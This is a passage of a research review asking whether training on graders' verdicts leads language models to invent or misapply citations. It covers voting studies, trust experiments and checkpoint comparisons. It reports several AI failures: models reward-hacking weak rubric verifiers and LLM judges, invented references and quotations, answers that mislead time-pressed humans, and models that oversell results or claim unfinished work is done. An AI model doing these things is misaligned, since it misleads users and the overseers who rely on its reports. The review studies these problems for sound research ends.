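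The comparison between supporting and irrelevant citations uses only about 800 conversations, and a language model classified the citations. In many of the citations classified as irrelevant, the page was loosely related to the claim or the claim went slightly beyond what the page said, so a voter could have opened the page and still missed the problem. Answers with more irrelevant citations may also have made more claims, and voters may have liked them for that reason. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their results are correlations.

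Length had a coefficient of 0.334, larger than that of any citation feature. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reanalyzed the votes and found that the number of citations still mattered across the whole dataset after accounting for length. But in conversations where both answers cited at least one news source, length still had a significant effect and the number of citations no longer did. Perhaps voters care more about seeing some respectable sources than about seeing many, or perhaps the effect was harder to detect in this smaller set of conversations.

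### Votes from researchers

Researchers seem harder to impress. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar website for scientific questions. (This is a different team from the two earlier ones with a Zhao as first author.) They recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave them an hour of training. Both models in a contest received the same 30 passages from scientific papers, and software stripped their answers of bold type, bullet points and other formatting that might sway voters.

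The table compares the coefficients from the two websites.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| More supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |

In SciArena, one more unit of bad citations would lower an answer's chance of winning a vote from 50% to about 46%. This analysis covers 3,000 votes, and a language model again labelled the citations.

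One of the failed answers that Zhao and colleagues describe contains such a citation. A user asked whether researchers tend to expand existing partnerships or form new ones during a crisis such as the pandemic. Llama 4 Scout answered that they expand existing ones and cited a real paper. But the paper was about emergency managers, not researchers, and reported that they had worked with both existing and new partners.

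*OmniScientist* (2025) reports that when people voted on scholarly answers, those with more citations consistently won higher preference scores, even when they discussed each reference only briefly. They often beat answers that cited more selectively. This finding is about the number of citations, so it doesn't show whether voters would have noticed bad ones.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 SciArena pairs in which researchers had picked a winner. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which depends on how many different sources an answer cites and how evenly it cites them. If $p_i$ is the share of citations that go to source $i$, then

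$$\text{diversity} = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An answer that cites four papers, once each, has a diversity of 2. An answer that cites one paper three times and another once also has four citations, but its diversity is only 0.81.

When an answer's advantage in diversity increased by one standard deviation, it became 1.8 percentage points more likely to win (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.5). The same increase in the number of citations made it 3.5 points less likely to win (1.8 to 5.3). The analysis controlled for the length of the answers, the content unique to each, the age of the cited papers, and differences among models and subjects.

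The analysis also held diversity constant, so the penalty applies mainly to extra citations that add little variety, such as repeated citations of the same paper. It doesn't follow that researchers would mark down an answer for citing more papers.

Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in 169 pairs from another collection, ResearchQA, with larger but much less precise effects (+11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 for number). The researchers who judged those pairs also disliked answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list (−10.1 points), a fault readers can spot without opening any source.

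### Why the votes disagree

Statistical controls explain part of the disagreement about quantity. In SciArena, the coefficient for number of citations was slightly positive in the simpler analysis but negative once Hou and colleagues controlled for diversity and the other features. The measures also differ, since Search Arena counts cited sources, which is closer to Hou and colleagues' measure of diversity than to their number of citations. Both groups of voters may therefore like a range of sources.

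The controls can't explain why irrelevant citations helped answers in Search Arena but hurt them in SciArena, because both teams made that comparison in much the same way. Access to the sources probably isn't the whole explanation either. The researchers who voted in SciArena could consult the cited papers, but Search Arena's voters could presumably open the cited web pages too, and we can't tell from the votes alone how often either group did so.

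Expertise seems a more likely reason. A researcher who asks about a familiar subject may recognize from a paper's title that it is irrelevant. But the websites also differed in their questions, their sources and how carefully they prepared the voters. Separating these influences would require showing the same pairs of answers to experts and laypeople, with and without the sources.

The choice of graders therefore matters for training. The public's votes fit the argument fairly well, but the researchers' votes mostly count against it, because researchers favored citations that supported the claims and penalized bad ones.

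### Language models as judges

Hou and colleagues had four open-weight language models judge the SciArena pairs. The models saw the answers but couldn't open the sources. One of the models, Skywork-Critic, had been trained as a reward model. The table shows the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points, for an increase of one standard deviation. Asterisks mark changes that were not distinguishable from zero.

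| Judge | More varied sources | More citations | Greater length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | +1.4* | +11.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | −0.4* | +9.4 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0* |

All four models favored varied sources more strongly than the researchers did, but none significantly favored a larger number of citations. Skywork-Critic penalized extra citations heavily. A developer who trained on its verdicts would probably get a model that cites a wide range of papers once each rather than packing its answers with citations. Training on another judge's verdicts could produce a different result.

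Hou and colleagues also tested whether damaged references affected the judges' preferences. In each ResearchQA pair, they altered one answer's reference list and left its text alone. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years reduced the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Swapping the web addresses, so that titles led to the wrong pages, reduced it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the four judges.

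The judges therefore responded to some errors in the references, but their scores did not clearly reflect whether the references were valid. Wrong past years lowered an answer's score more than future years did, although a future date is obviously impossible. The judges were least sensitive to swapped web addresses, an error that a person would normally find by following the link.

Even the best language models are poor substitutes for expert graders on such questions. Zhao and colleagues asked 14 models to predict which of two SciArena answers a researcher had preferred. The most accurate, OpenAI's o3, was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second researcher from a similar field agreed with the first 82% of the time.

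### Trust without checking

Experiments can test whether citations cause people to rate an answer more highly, which votes can't show. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults AI-written search answers to questions such as how often adults need vaccines, and randomly chose who saw reference links. People who saw links trusted the answers more and were more willing to share them, and invalid links raised trust as much as valid ones.

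In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask their own questions and rate their trust in short chatbot answers from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, which suggests that having any citation matters more than having many.

Some participants saw citations the software had taken at random from other people's questions. According to the paper's abstract, citations raised trust even then, but the paper's regression gives weaker support for this. Relevant citations added 0.39 points, and making them random took away 0.27, leaving a gain of about 0.13. That could easily be chance, especially since the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as coming from ten different people. Li and Aral's larger, preregistered experiment is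 better evidence that people fail to distinguish good references from bad ones.

In the smaller experiment, Ding and colleagues recorded a citation check for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%). Moving the mouse over a citation to see its address was enough to count as a check. People who checked tended to trust the answer less, though they may have checked because they already doubted it.

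Records of ordinary searches show that people check sources even less. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on a cited source in just 1% of visits to pages with one of Google's AI summaries. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people hovered over and clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12% of references respectively. Participants were still highly satisfied, including with systems whose references were less accurate.

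These figures describe users. Paid graders may have the time and instructions to open sources, so low click rates are most relevant when developers train on votes or ratings from ordinary users.

In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) showed 402 participants pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which needed a citation more. Participants most often chose medical claims, picking them over vaguely worded sentences 76% of the time. They chose sentences with numbers 62% of the time. People want citations most where a mistake could do harm, so their preference for citations isn't just about appearance.

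The best language models matched the participants' choices only a little over 60% of the time. Only one person judged each pair, so some of the mismatch may come from disagreement among people. Ando and Harada then trained five models on half of the choices. Agreement improved by about 9% to 12% for three models and fell slightly for the other two. Preference training can therefore change which sentences a model selects as worth citing, but this experiment did not train the models to judge whether a source supports the sentence.

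### Scoring well on a checklist

Developers also train models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A language model, called the verifier, marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first and last, its reward is 7/10.

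Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model this way on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies also marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but their marks were not used in training.

With the weak verifier, the reward rose sharply while the marks from the three outside judges soon leveled off. Among the criteria that this verifier newly marked as met at each stage, the share that all three outside judges rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

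The verifier's most common mistake (33% of cases) was to accept an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. In another 21%, it accepted an answer for being on the right topic, although the answer didn't make the specific claim the criterion required.

Better verification solved only part of the problem. After the model was trained with the stronger verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred it to the version from before training, but judges without the rubric preferred the earlier version. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics caused this by mostly rewarding the presence of particular content, though their evidence is only correlational.

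The study shows that a model can learn to satisfy a checklist while its answers get worse in ways the checklist doesn't cover. It didn't test citations, so it can't show that rubric training produces bad ones, but a rubric for research reports could have the same gap. If a criterion requires an answer to cite a recent clinical trial, a verifier that sees only the answer may give credit for an invented trial, or for a real one whose findings the answer misreports. A stronger verifier might recognize some of these errors from memory, but it would have to open the sources to catch the rest.

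## Does post-training make models fabricate citations?

Comparing models before and after post-training is one way to test whether training on graders' verdicts teaches them to invent references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* made this comparison in November 2026 and found far more fabrication after post-training, but that result is consistent with at least three explanations.

### Three claims and their predictions

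One claim is that answers that looked well sourced scored higher in training, which made the model more likely to write them. This can happen even if the model has no information about the graders.

A stronger claim is that post-training makes the model optimize for approval, choosing references that match an internal estimate of what a reader or grader will accept. Such a model would cite differently if it predicted that someone would check the references.

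A more ordinary explanation is that post-training teaches models to do what users ask. If a user asks for five references and the model can recall only two, it may make up the other three, even if graders never preferred answers because of their references.

All three claims predict that models will invent more references after post-training than before, and more when a user asks for them. The table gives rough predictions for other situations.

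| Situation | Training favored the look of sourcing | The model aims at approval | The model obeys a request to cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks for references | Still invents some | Invents some where they would impress | Invents few |
| The model learns that someone will check every reference | Little change | Invents fewer | Little change |
| The prompt welcomes an admission of uncertainty | Invents somewhat fewer | Invents far fewer | Invents far fewer |
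| Developers stop rewarding citations but still teach obedience | Invents fewer | Invents fewer | Little change |

More than one claim can be true at once. For example, graders might reward a model for obeying requests and judge whether it obeyed by counting the references.

### Twelve models and four prompts

Zain Naboulsi, the study's only author, publicly registered its hypotheses and analysis before asking a model any questions. The 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each field, 100 questions concern well-known works, 100 concern rarely cited real works, and 100 concern works that don't exist. To check that the works in the last group didn't exist, software searched for similar titles and rejected any question with a close match.

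Naboulsi used three open-weight models whose developers have published checkpoints, or saved versions, from several stages of training. The models were Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each had four checkpoints, for a total of twelve: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after preference training, and the final release.

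Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts. One was the question alone. The others added a request for at least two academic citations, a statement that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, or a request for at least three detailed paragraphs with no mention of sources. None of the models could search the web.

On obscure works, the estimated share of answers containing at least one invented reference rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final releases. Answers that cited nothing counted as clean.

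### More citing or more inventing?

The base models had low fabrication rates because they seldom cited anything. The table uses the results for all questions and prompts. The third row for each model shows the approximate share of answers with citations that included a fabricated one, calculated by dividing the second row by the first.

| | Base | Fine-tuned | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
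| **OLMo 2 13B:** answers with a citation | 5.3% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |
| Answers with an invented citation | 3.3% | 34.1% | 49.4% | 48.9% |
| Invented, as a share of citing answers | 62% | 62% | 65% | 64% |
| **Tülu 3 8B:** answers with a citation | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| Answers with an invented citation | 9.4% | 35.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| Invented, as a share of citing answers | 44% | 58% | 64% | 66% |
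| **Tülu 3 70B:** answers with a citation | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Answers with an invented citation | 9.0% | 28.5% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Invented, as a share of citing answers | 48% | 43% | 48% | 48% |

For OLMo 2 and the larger Tülu 3, post-training hardly changed how often an answer with citations included a fabricated one. These two models fabricated more citations overall because they cited far more often. For the smaller Tülu 3, the rate rose, perhaps partly because its answers with citations contained more of them, giving it more chances to fabricate one. The comparison is rough because a base model may have cited mostly on particular questions or prompts.

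This doesn't rule out post-training as a cause. If graders reward answers that look well sourced, a model should learn to cite more often, whether or not it can identify a suitable work. But it would also cite more often if it had only learned that people expect references.

Most of the rise in each model (60% to 68%) occurred during supervised fine-tuning, which comes before preference training and uses example answers and no reward model. Preference training then added another 12 to 16 percentage points, so it may still have contributed. The last stage added almost nothing.

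Training a model to imitate example answers could be enough to teach it to fabricate citations. If an example cites a paper that the model barely encountered in pretraining, the model may learn to put a reference there without learning which papers exist. The examples could also pass on habits that another model learned from its reward, because developers often use post-trained models to write them. Naboulsi's study can't test either idea, because it compares finished checkpoints and doesn't vary their training.

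### Asking for citations

The clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. In the post-trained models, asking for citations raised the estimated share of fabricated answers from 34% to 74%. Asking for a long answer raised it to only about 45%, so length can't explain most of the effect. In the base models, asking for citations lowered the share from 9% to under 1%, largely because those models mostly stopped citing sources.

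The size of the increase depends on how the citations are checked. Naboulsi later added a recheck of citations that the software had passed as real. Without that recheck, the increase was from 32% to 57%.

The next table combines base and post-trained models. It shows the share of answers with an invented citation.

| Subject of the question | Question alone | Citations requested | Uncertainty welcomed | Long answer requested |
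|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known work | 16% | 45% | 11% | 14% |
| Obscure work | 29% | 51% | 8% | 30% |
| Nonexistent work | 55% | 61% | 14% | 68% |

Asking for a long answer made a clear difference only when the work didn't exist. A longer answer may give a model more room to accept the false premise that the work exists and describe it.

One sentence welcoming uncertainty cut fabrication on obscure works from 29% to 8%. It also cut the share of answers that cited anything from 68% to 32%, so users may have lost some real references. But among answers that cited something, the share with a fabricated citation fell from about half to about a third.

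A model that follows instructions should behave this way, citing more when asked for citations and less when told that uncertainty is welcome. A model that seeks approval might do the same, since it can infer from each prompt what the user wants. The results fit less well with a fixed habit of adding references for show, although training could teach a model to cite in some circumstances and not in others.

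Even when nobody asked for citations, about a third of the post-trained models' answers contained a fabrication, which is harder to explain as simple obedience. Naboulsi treats these citations as unprompted, but also describes the questions as asking for particular works. If so, a model may have cited a work to answer the question. Ordinary factual questions that don't mention any publication would be a better test.

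Naboulsi accepts that obedience could explain the main result. The request for a long answer rules out length as the main cause, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model learned to please graders or to comply with requests.

### The missing concentration on obscure works

Post-training raised fabrication about as steeply on obscure works as on famous ones. With each stage of training, the odds of fabrication grew 9% more for obscure works than for famous ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% less to 21% more. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be greatest on obscure works, because the model probably can't recall the real source and so seemed especially likely to invent one.

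The experiment might have missed a real difference because Naboulsi tested 12 checkpoints instead of the planned 23, which left a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. After finding this shortfall, Naboulsi added three more checkpoints from the original list: an assistant that Meta built from Llama 3.1 70B, and the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 72B.

With fifteen checkpoints, the chance of detecting the difference rose to 83%, but the difference still didn't appear. The estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, with the odds growing 7% less per stage on obscure works (95% confidence interval 14% less to 1% more). A small effect remains possible, because the chance of detection was only 69% under the strictest correction for testing several hypotheses.

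This result is only weak evidence against the idea that training favored answers that looked well sourced. A grader who never opens the sources can't tell whether references on obscure subjects are less real than those on famous ones. Such a grader would reward citations on every subject, which could produce the broad rise that Naboulsi found. The prediction also assumed that a model would take special advantage of obscure subjects.

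In the fifteen-model analysis, asking for citations still increased fabrication in the post-trained models, from 35% to 75%. Unexpectedly, it also increased fabrication in Qwen2.5 72B, one of the added base models, from 48% of answers to 72%, while the other three base models fabricated less. Naboulsi doesn't know why. Qwen's pretraining text may have included many instructions with answers, which would have taught it to comply before post-training. If so, a model labeled "base" may already have learned to follow instructions.

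### A trace inside the model

Naboulsi also tested whether the internal activity of the final version of Tülu 3 8B distinguishes invented references from real ones. The test used a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

The first probe, trained to separate true from false general statements, scored 0.947 on new statements of the same sort but only 0.434 on the model's citations, no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. A second probe, trained on citations from half of the questions and tested on the other half, scored 0.886. The model's activity therefore contains information about which references are invented, but the probe for general truthfulness didn't detect it.

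The second probe shares two weaknesses with the classifiers of Chen and colleagues: it may be detecting how familiar a work is, and it was applied only to references that the model had already written. Naboulsi tried to rule out difficulty by measuring how often the base model gave any citation for each question, and this measure predicted almost nothing. But it was based on only four answers per question, and how often a model gives citations is a poor measure of whether it knows the work. None of these results show whether the model invents references to win approval.

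### A preference for quantity

Naboulsi also tested whether a grader that never checks sources would favor the post-trained models. The test used a small preference model based on only four features of an answer: the number of citations, their format, how plausible the authors looked, and how plausible the journals looked. This model rated the final OLMo 2's answer above the base version's in 86% of 3,600 pairs.

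This figure is weak evidence about real reward models. The preference model was trained on 14,400 Tülu 3 answers, half of them from post-trained models, and the paper mentions no human preferences among them. The model seems to have learned only to tell post-trained answers from base ones. The post-trained versions of both Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 cite far more than their base versions, so it could do well just by counting citations.

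When both answers had the same number of citations, the rate fell to 52%. Of those 904 pairs, 856 were ties, which the calculation counts as half a win for each side:

$$\frac{38 + 856/2}{904} = 51.5\%$$

Only 48 pairs had a winner, and the winner was post-trained in 38 of them. The three features that measure how scholarly a citation looks therefore made almost no difference. Naboulsi concludes that such a grader rewards quantity, but doesn't claim that convincing details fooled it. The result doesn't show whether actual graders reward quantity, and the researchers who voted in SciArena mostly didn't.

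### What the experiment left out

Naboulsi alone labeled the citations used to validate the automated checks. In a sample of 150 citations, Naboulsi agreed with about 78% of the checks' "fabricated" verdicts, and the checks missed about 22% of the fabrications. The language model that did most of the checking also became stricter partway through, and its share of "fabricated" verdicts rose from 37% to 49%. Naboulsi found no sign that this affected one training stage more than another, so the large differences between stages are more reliable than the exact percentages.

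The study recorded no misrepresented sources because its checker was instructed not to judge whether a source supported the claim it was cited for. The results therefore apply only to invented references. Search products and agents more often cite real pages that don't support their claims than invent references.

Naboulsi also planned to test closed commercial models but didn't. The largest model in the study had 72 billion parameters, and later assistants may behave differently. Post-training doesn't always make a model more likely to guess. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 52% of the factual questions discussed by Kalai and colleagues, compared with 1% for o4-mini.

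### When graders can't see the evidence

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) presented earlier evidence that training can make errors more convincing. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of preference training at the time.) They trained a small model to answer questions about long passages by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. People then had three minutes to decide whether the model was right.

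The researchers used two reward models, one trained on votes from a public chatbot website and one on people's judgments of similar arguments. Training with either one made people accept the model's answers more often, by 9.4 and 6.0 percentage points, but barely improved its accuracy. Among questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose by about 24 points. In a similar test with computer programs, it rose by 18 points.

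Some of these arguments contained invented evidence. In one, the model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a judge replied that the statistics showed the answer was correct. But the model had also invented evidence before the training. Wen and colleagues report that its earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and that the later ones were more convincing. The study doesn't show that the model invented evidence more often after the training.

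A later reanalysis casts doubt on how widely the result applies. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original study's code cut each passage so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable. As a result, the trained model could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognize it because it wasn't given the passage at all.

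Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model that could read texts of that length, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern didn't return, so the missing text can't fully explain it. They repeated only one of the three setups and didn't rerun the tests with people.

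In a reply printed with the critique, the original researchers said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long text for every answer. This setup is a poor model of careful training, but it resembles grading a research summary without opening its sources. Together, the two experiments suggest that the risk of fabricated citations is greatest when neither the writer nor the grader has the evidence, though the effect may not appear even then.

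More recently, *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model to answer questions, using GPT-4o's judgments as the reward. After about 400 training steps, the model's judged accuracy on a separate set of factual questions jumped from about 5% to 95%, but only 6.7% of the answers GPT-4o marked correct contained the right answer. The model had learned a style, with headings, bullet points and bold type, that GPT-4o accepted. The three other models in the experiment showed no such jump, so a flawed judge doesn't always have this effect.

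In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3 8B with a reward based on the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answer. On 320 yes-or-no legal questions, the share of responses that gave an answer in the required form fell from 90% to 11%. After training, 89% of the model's citations were implausible inventions, many with garbled names of famous cases.

Unlike Naboulsi's, this experiment changes the reward, so it gives better evidence about cause. It shows that a model rewarded only for the look of legal writing can learn to produce that look and little else. But no sensible developer would use such a reward alone, and a small model without search would invent many cases anyway, so the 89% doesn't measure how much the training added. Sahoo and Shenk call the model's evasion strategic, partly because its accuracy rose from 56% to 66% on the questions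 it did answer. The 66% is based on about 35 answers, so chance could explain the rise. A simpler explanation for the evasion is that the model stopped answering because answers earned no reward.

### Does the model aim at approval?

The most direct evidence comes from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reports that 0.38% of responses from o1-preview, an early model of this kind, contained hallucinations that seemed intentional, because the reasoning showed some awareness that the answer was wrong. In most of these cases, users asked for references to articles, websites or books that the model couldn't look up, and it made up plausible ones.

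Ignorance alone can't explain such cases, but the model may have put obeying the request for references ahead of accuracy. *Why is o1 so deceptive?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that fake references don't satisfy the request, because users want real ones and the model would say so if asked. On this view, a model that invents references follows the wording of the request but ignores its purpose. Training could have caused this by rewarding answers that looked compliant, but a model might also fail to apply what it knows about the user's wishes while it is writing.

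Some alignment researchers see the same pattern in other kinds of work. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that models oversell their results, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large tasks that are hard to check. Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and expects the main cause to be reinforcement learning with poor grading on such tasks.

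Greenblatt attributes much of the behavior to a mix of motives and rules of thumb that did well in training, and doubts that the models have a single coherent goal or intend sabotage. For citations, this is closer to the claim that training favored text that looks sourced than to the stronger claim that models aim at approval.

A reader who had seen similar problems asked in a reply on Redwood Research's blog how much of this was misalignment and how much was lack of ability. A model may misreport its work because it can't assess that work accurately. Similarly, a model that cites a real paper for a finding the paper doesn't contain may have misread the paper.

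*Why do models task game?* suggests that a model that only seems to complete a task may also be using a crude rule of thumb, or trying to do what the user wants and getting it wrong. The post compares a model's behavior across many situations to find out which explanation fits. For citations, researchers could ask the same model for the same references while changing only who will read them and whether that person will look them up. Naboulsi's four prompts specified what to write but not whether anyone would check it.

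## What changes when citations are checked?

Developers can check citations during training and reward the model for good ones. Software or readers can also check them after the model writes its answer.

### A reward that depends on the sources

*WebGPT* (2021) and *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describe the first models trained on people's judgments of cited answers. WebGPT searched the web, and its reward was based on which of its cited answers people preferred. The second model, GopherCite, had to support its answers with quotations, and its software let it quote only exact text from the documents it had retrieved, so it couldn't invent a quotation. Human raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. During training, a separate model scored that support.

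*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes a small deep-research agent from November 2025. The team first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate about 16,000 examples, mostly written by GPT-5, and then used reinforcement learning on long research questions. The main reward came from rubrics that another model kept updating during training. A separate citation reward came from an LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which read the passages the agent cited.

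The citation reward has two parts. The first is the share of cited passage identifiers that match something the agent retrieved:

$$V = \frac{\text{cited identifiers that match a retrieved passage}}{\text{all cited identifiers}}$$

For the second part, the judge gives each claim two scores. The support score *r* is 1 if the cited passages fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. The relevance score *p* is 1 if the passages are relevant and 0 if they aren't. A claim without a citation gets *p* = 1, and its *r* is 1 if it needs no source and 0 if it does. The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two, and the reward combines the average claim score *F* with *V*:

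$$f = \frac{2rp}{r+p} \qquad\qquad \text{reward} = 0.6\,F + 0.4\,V$$

If *r* and *p* are both 0, so is *f*. Shao and colleagues call *r* recall and *p* precision, but *p* is a looser measure than citation precision because a passage can be relevant without supporting the claim.

Suppose a report on walking makes five claims:

| Claim | Citation | *r* | *p* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passage fully supports it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
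| 2 | Passage partly supports it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Passage is relevant but doesn't support it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Identifier matches no passage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | None, and none needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average claim score is 2.67/5, or 0.53. Three of the four identifiers match a passage, so *V* is 0.75 and the reward is

$$0.6 \times 0.53 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.62$$

Removing the made-up identifier from claim 4 would raise the reward to 0.72, and rewriting claim 3 to match its passage would raise it to 0.74. But removing only the citation from claim 3 would lower the reward to 0.59, because the claim would still score 0 and a smaller share of the identifiers would be valid.

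The formula therefore still gives some credit just for including citations. A report whose citations all lead to real passages, none of which support its claims, would earn 0.4. The same report without citations would earn 0 if every claim needed a source.

### Results with and without the reward

Shao and colleagues measured citation quality on 100 scientific questions. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge instead of the one used in training, so the gains aren't just the result of optimizing for the training judge's scoring.

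| Version of the model | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| After imitating examples | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.5 | 71.6 |

It's unclear how much of the last step came from the citation reward. The researchers switched it off after 650 training steps because it had stopped improving results and was slowing training. To test its effect, they continued training two copies of the model from that point to step 1,300, one with the reward and one without. On the scientific questions, the copy with the reward scored 86.4 and the copy without it 86.7.

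That comparison can't show that the citation reward was unnecessary, because both copies had already trained with it for 650 steps. The scores are also averages of four measures, only two of which concern citations, so better content could have offset worse citations. In the main run, the researchers switched the reward back on at step 3,350 because citation performance was dropping. This suggests the reward helped keep citations accurate, but the evidence comes from a single run. A run that never used the citation reward would be a better test.

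The results do show that reinforcement learning can accompany much better citations when the judge reads the sources. By contrast, the search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested had been rewarded only for correct answers and cited no better than the model they came from. Neither result shows why other models cite badly. A reward for supported claims could correct errors whether they came from missing knowledge, confusion among sources, or an earlier reward that encouraged them.

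Models can exploit even this reward. Shao and colleagues give the example of a model that copies retrieved text word for word to raise its citation score. Their evolving rubrics can penalize such copying once it appears.

### What a mistaken judge would teach

An LLM judge's mistakes become part of the reward. In July 2026, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* tested eight judges on a long report in which about 60% of the claims contained deliberate errors of 19 kinds, such as a changed date, reversed cause and effect or an exaggerated number. One altered claim describes a Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook, which is a relevant source but defines the series as an infinite sum.

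Only 115 of the 624 citations supported their claims. The table shows the errors made by three judges. Some of the counts were calculated from the paper's accuracy scores.

| Judge | Relative cost | Good citations rejected | Bad citations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 54 of 115 (47%) | 12 of 509 (2%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 21 of 115 (18%) | 71 of 509 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 37 of 115 (32%) | 15 of 509 (3%) |

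Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score for judging factual support, but the eight judges' scores were too close to separate statistically. It had also helped produce the labels it was tested against, which may have raised its score.

The paper concludes that the judges' main fault is rejecting good citations. That fits GPT-OSS-120B, but 43% of the citations that GPT-5.4-mini accepted were bad. That share would be much lower in a typical report, where more of the citations are good. If 70 of 100 citations were good and the error rates stayed the same, GPT-5.4-mini would accept about 57 good citations and 4 bad ones, and GPT-OSS-120B about 37 good ones and 1 bad one.

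A model trained with a lenient judge could learn to produce the kinds of bad citation the judge accepts, much as models in the rubric experiments learned to satisfy a weak verifier. With a strict judge, many good citations would get no reward, and the paper suggests the model might learn to hedge or cite less. Under DR Tulu's formula, the model could also increase its reward by making bland claims that need no source. These are predictions, since the researchers didn't train a model with any of the judges and tested the judges on only one document.

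### Correcting links after writing

Rao and colleagues turned their test for dead and invented links into a tool and gave it to three models. The models answered 435 questions from experts and could replace or remove links that failed.

| Model | Dead links without the tool | Dead links with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

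The remaining rates are probably somewhat higher than this. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked it or the page was behind a paywall. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified links in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, another 1% to 2% of each model's links would be dead. A more detailed breakdown also lists 2.4% of GPT-5.1's links as dead, perhaps because it includes links the model proposed and later dropped.

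The tool helped only if the model acted on the results. In a preliminary test, the much smaller GPT-5-nano ran the checks but kept proposing links that had already failed, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead.

A working link may not support the claim, and a correction tool could make this error harder to notice. If a model replaces a dead link with a live page on the same subject but leaves the sentence unchanged, the reader loses the warning the dead link gave.

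### Checking references against records

Shi and colleagues built a checker for academic references. It searches the web and scholarly sources for each cited work, then compares the details with those in the reference. In a test on references from real manuscripts, it caught 444 of 467 faulty references (95%) and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 sound ones (5%). If 2% of references are faulty, as assumed earlier, it would catch about 19 of the 20 faulty ones in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 51 sound ones, so a person would still need to look at everything it flagged.

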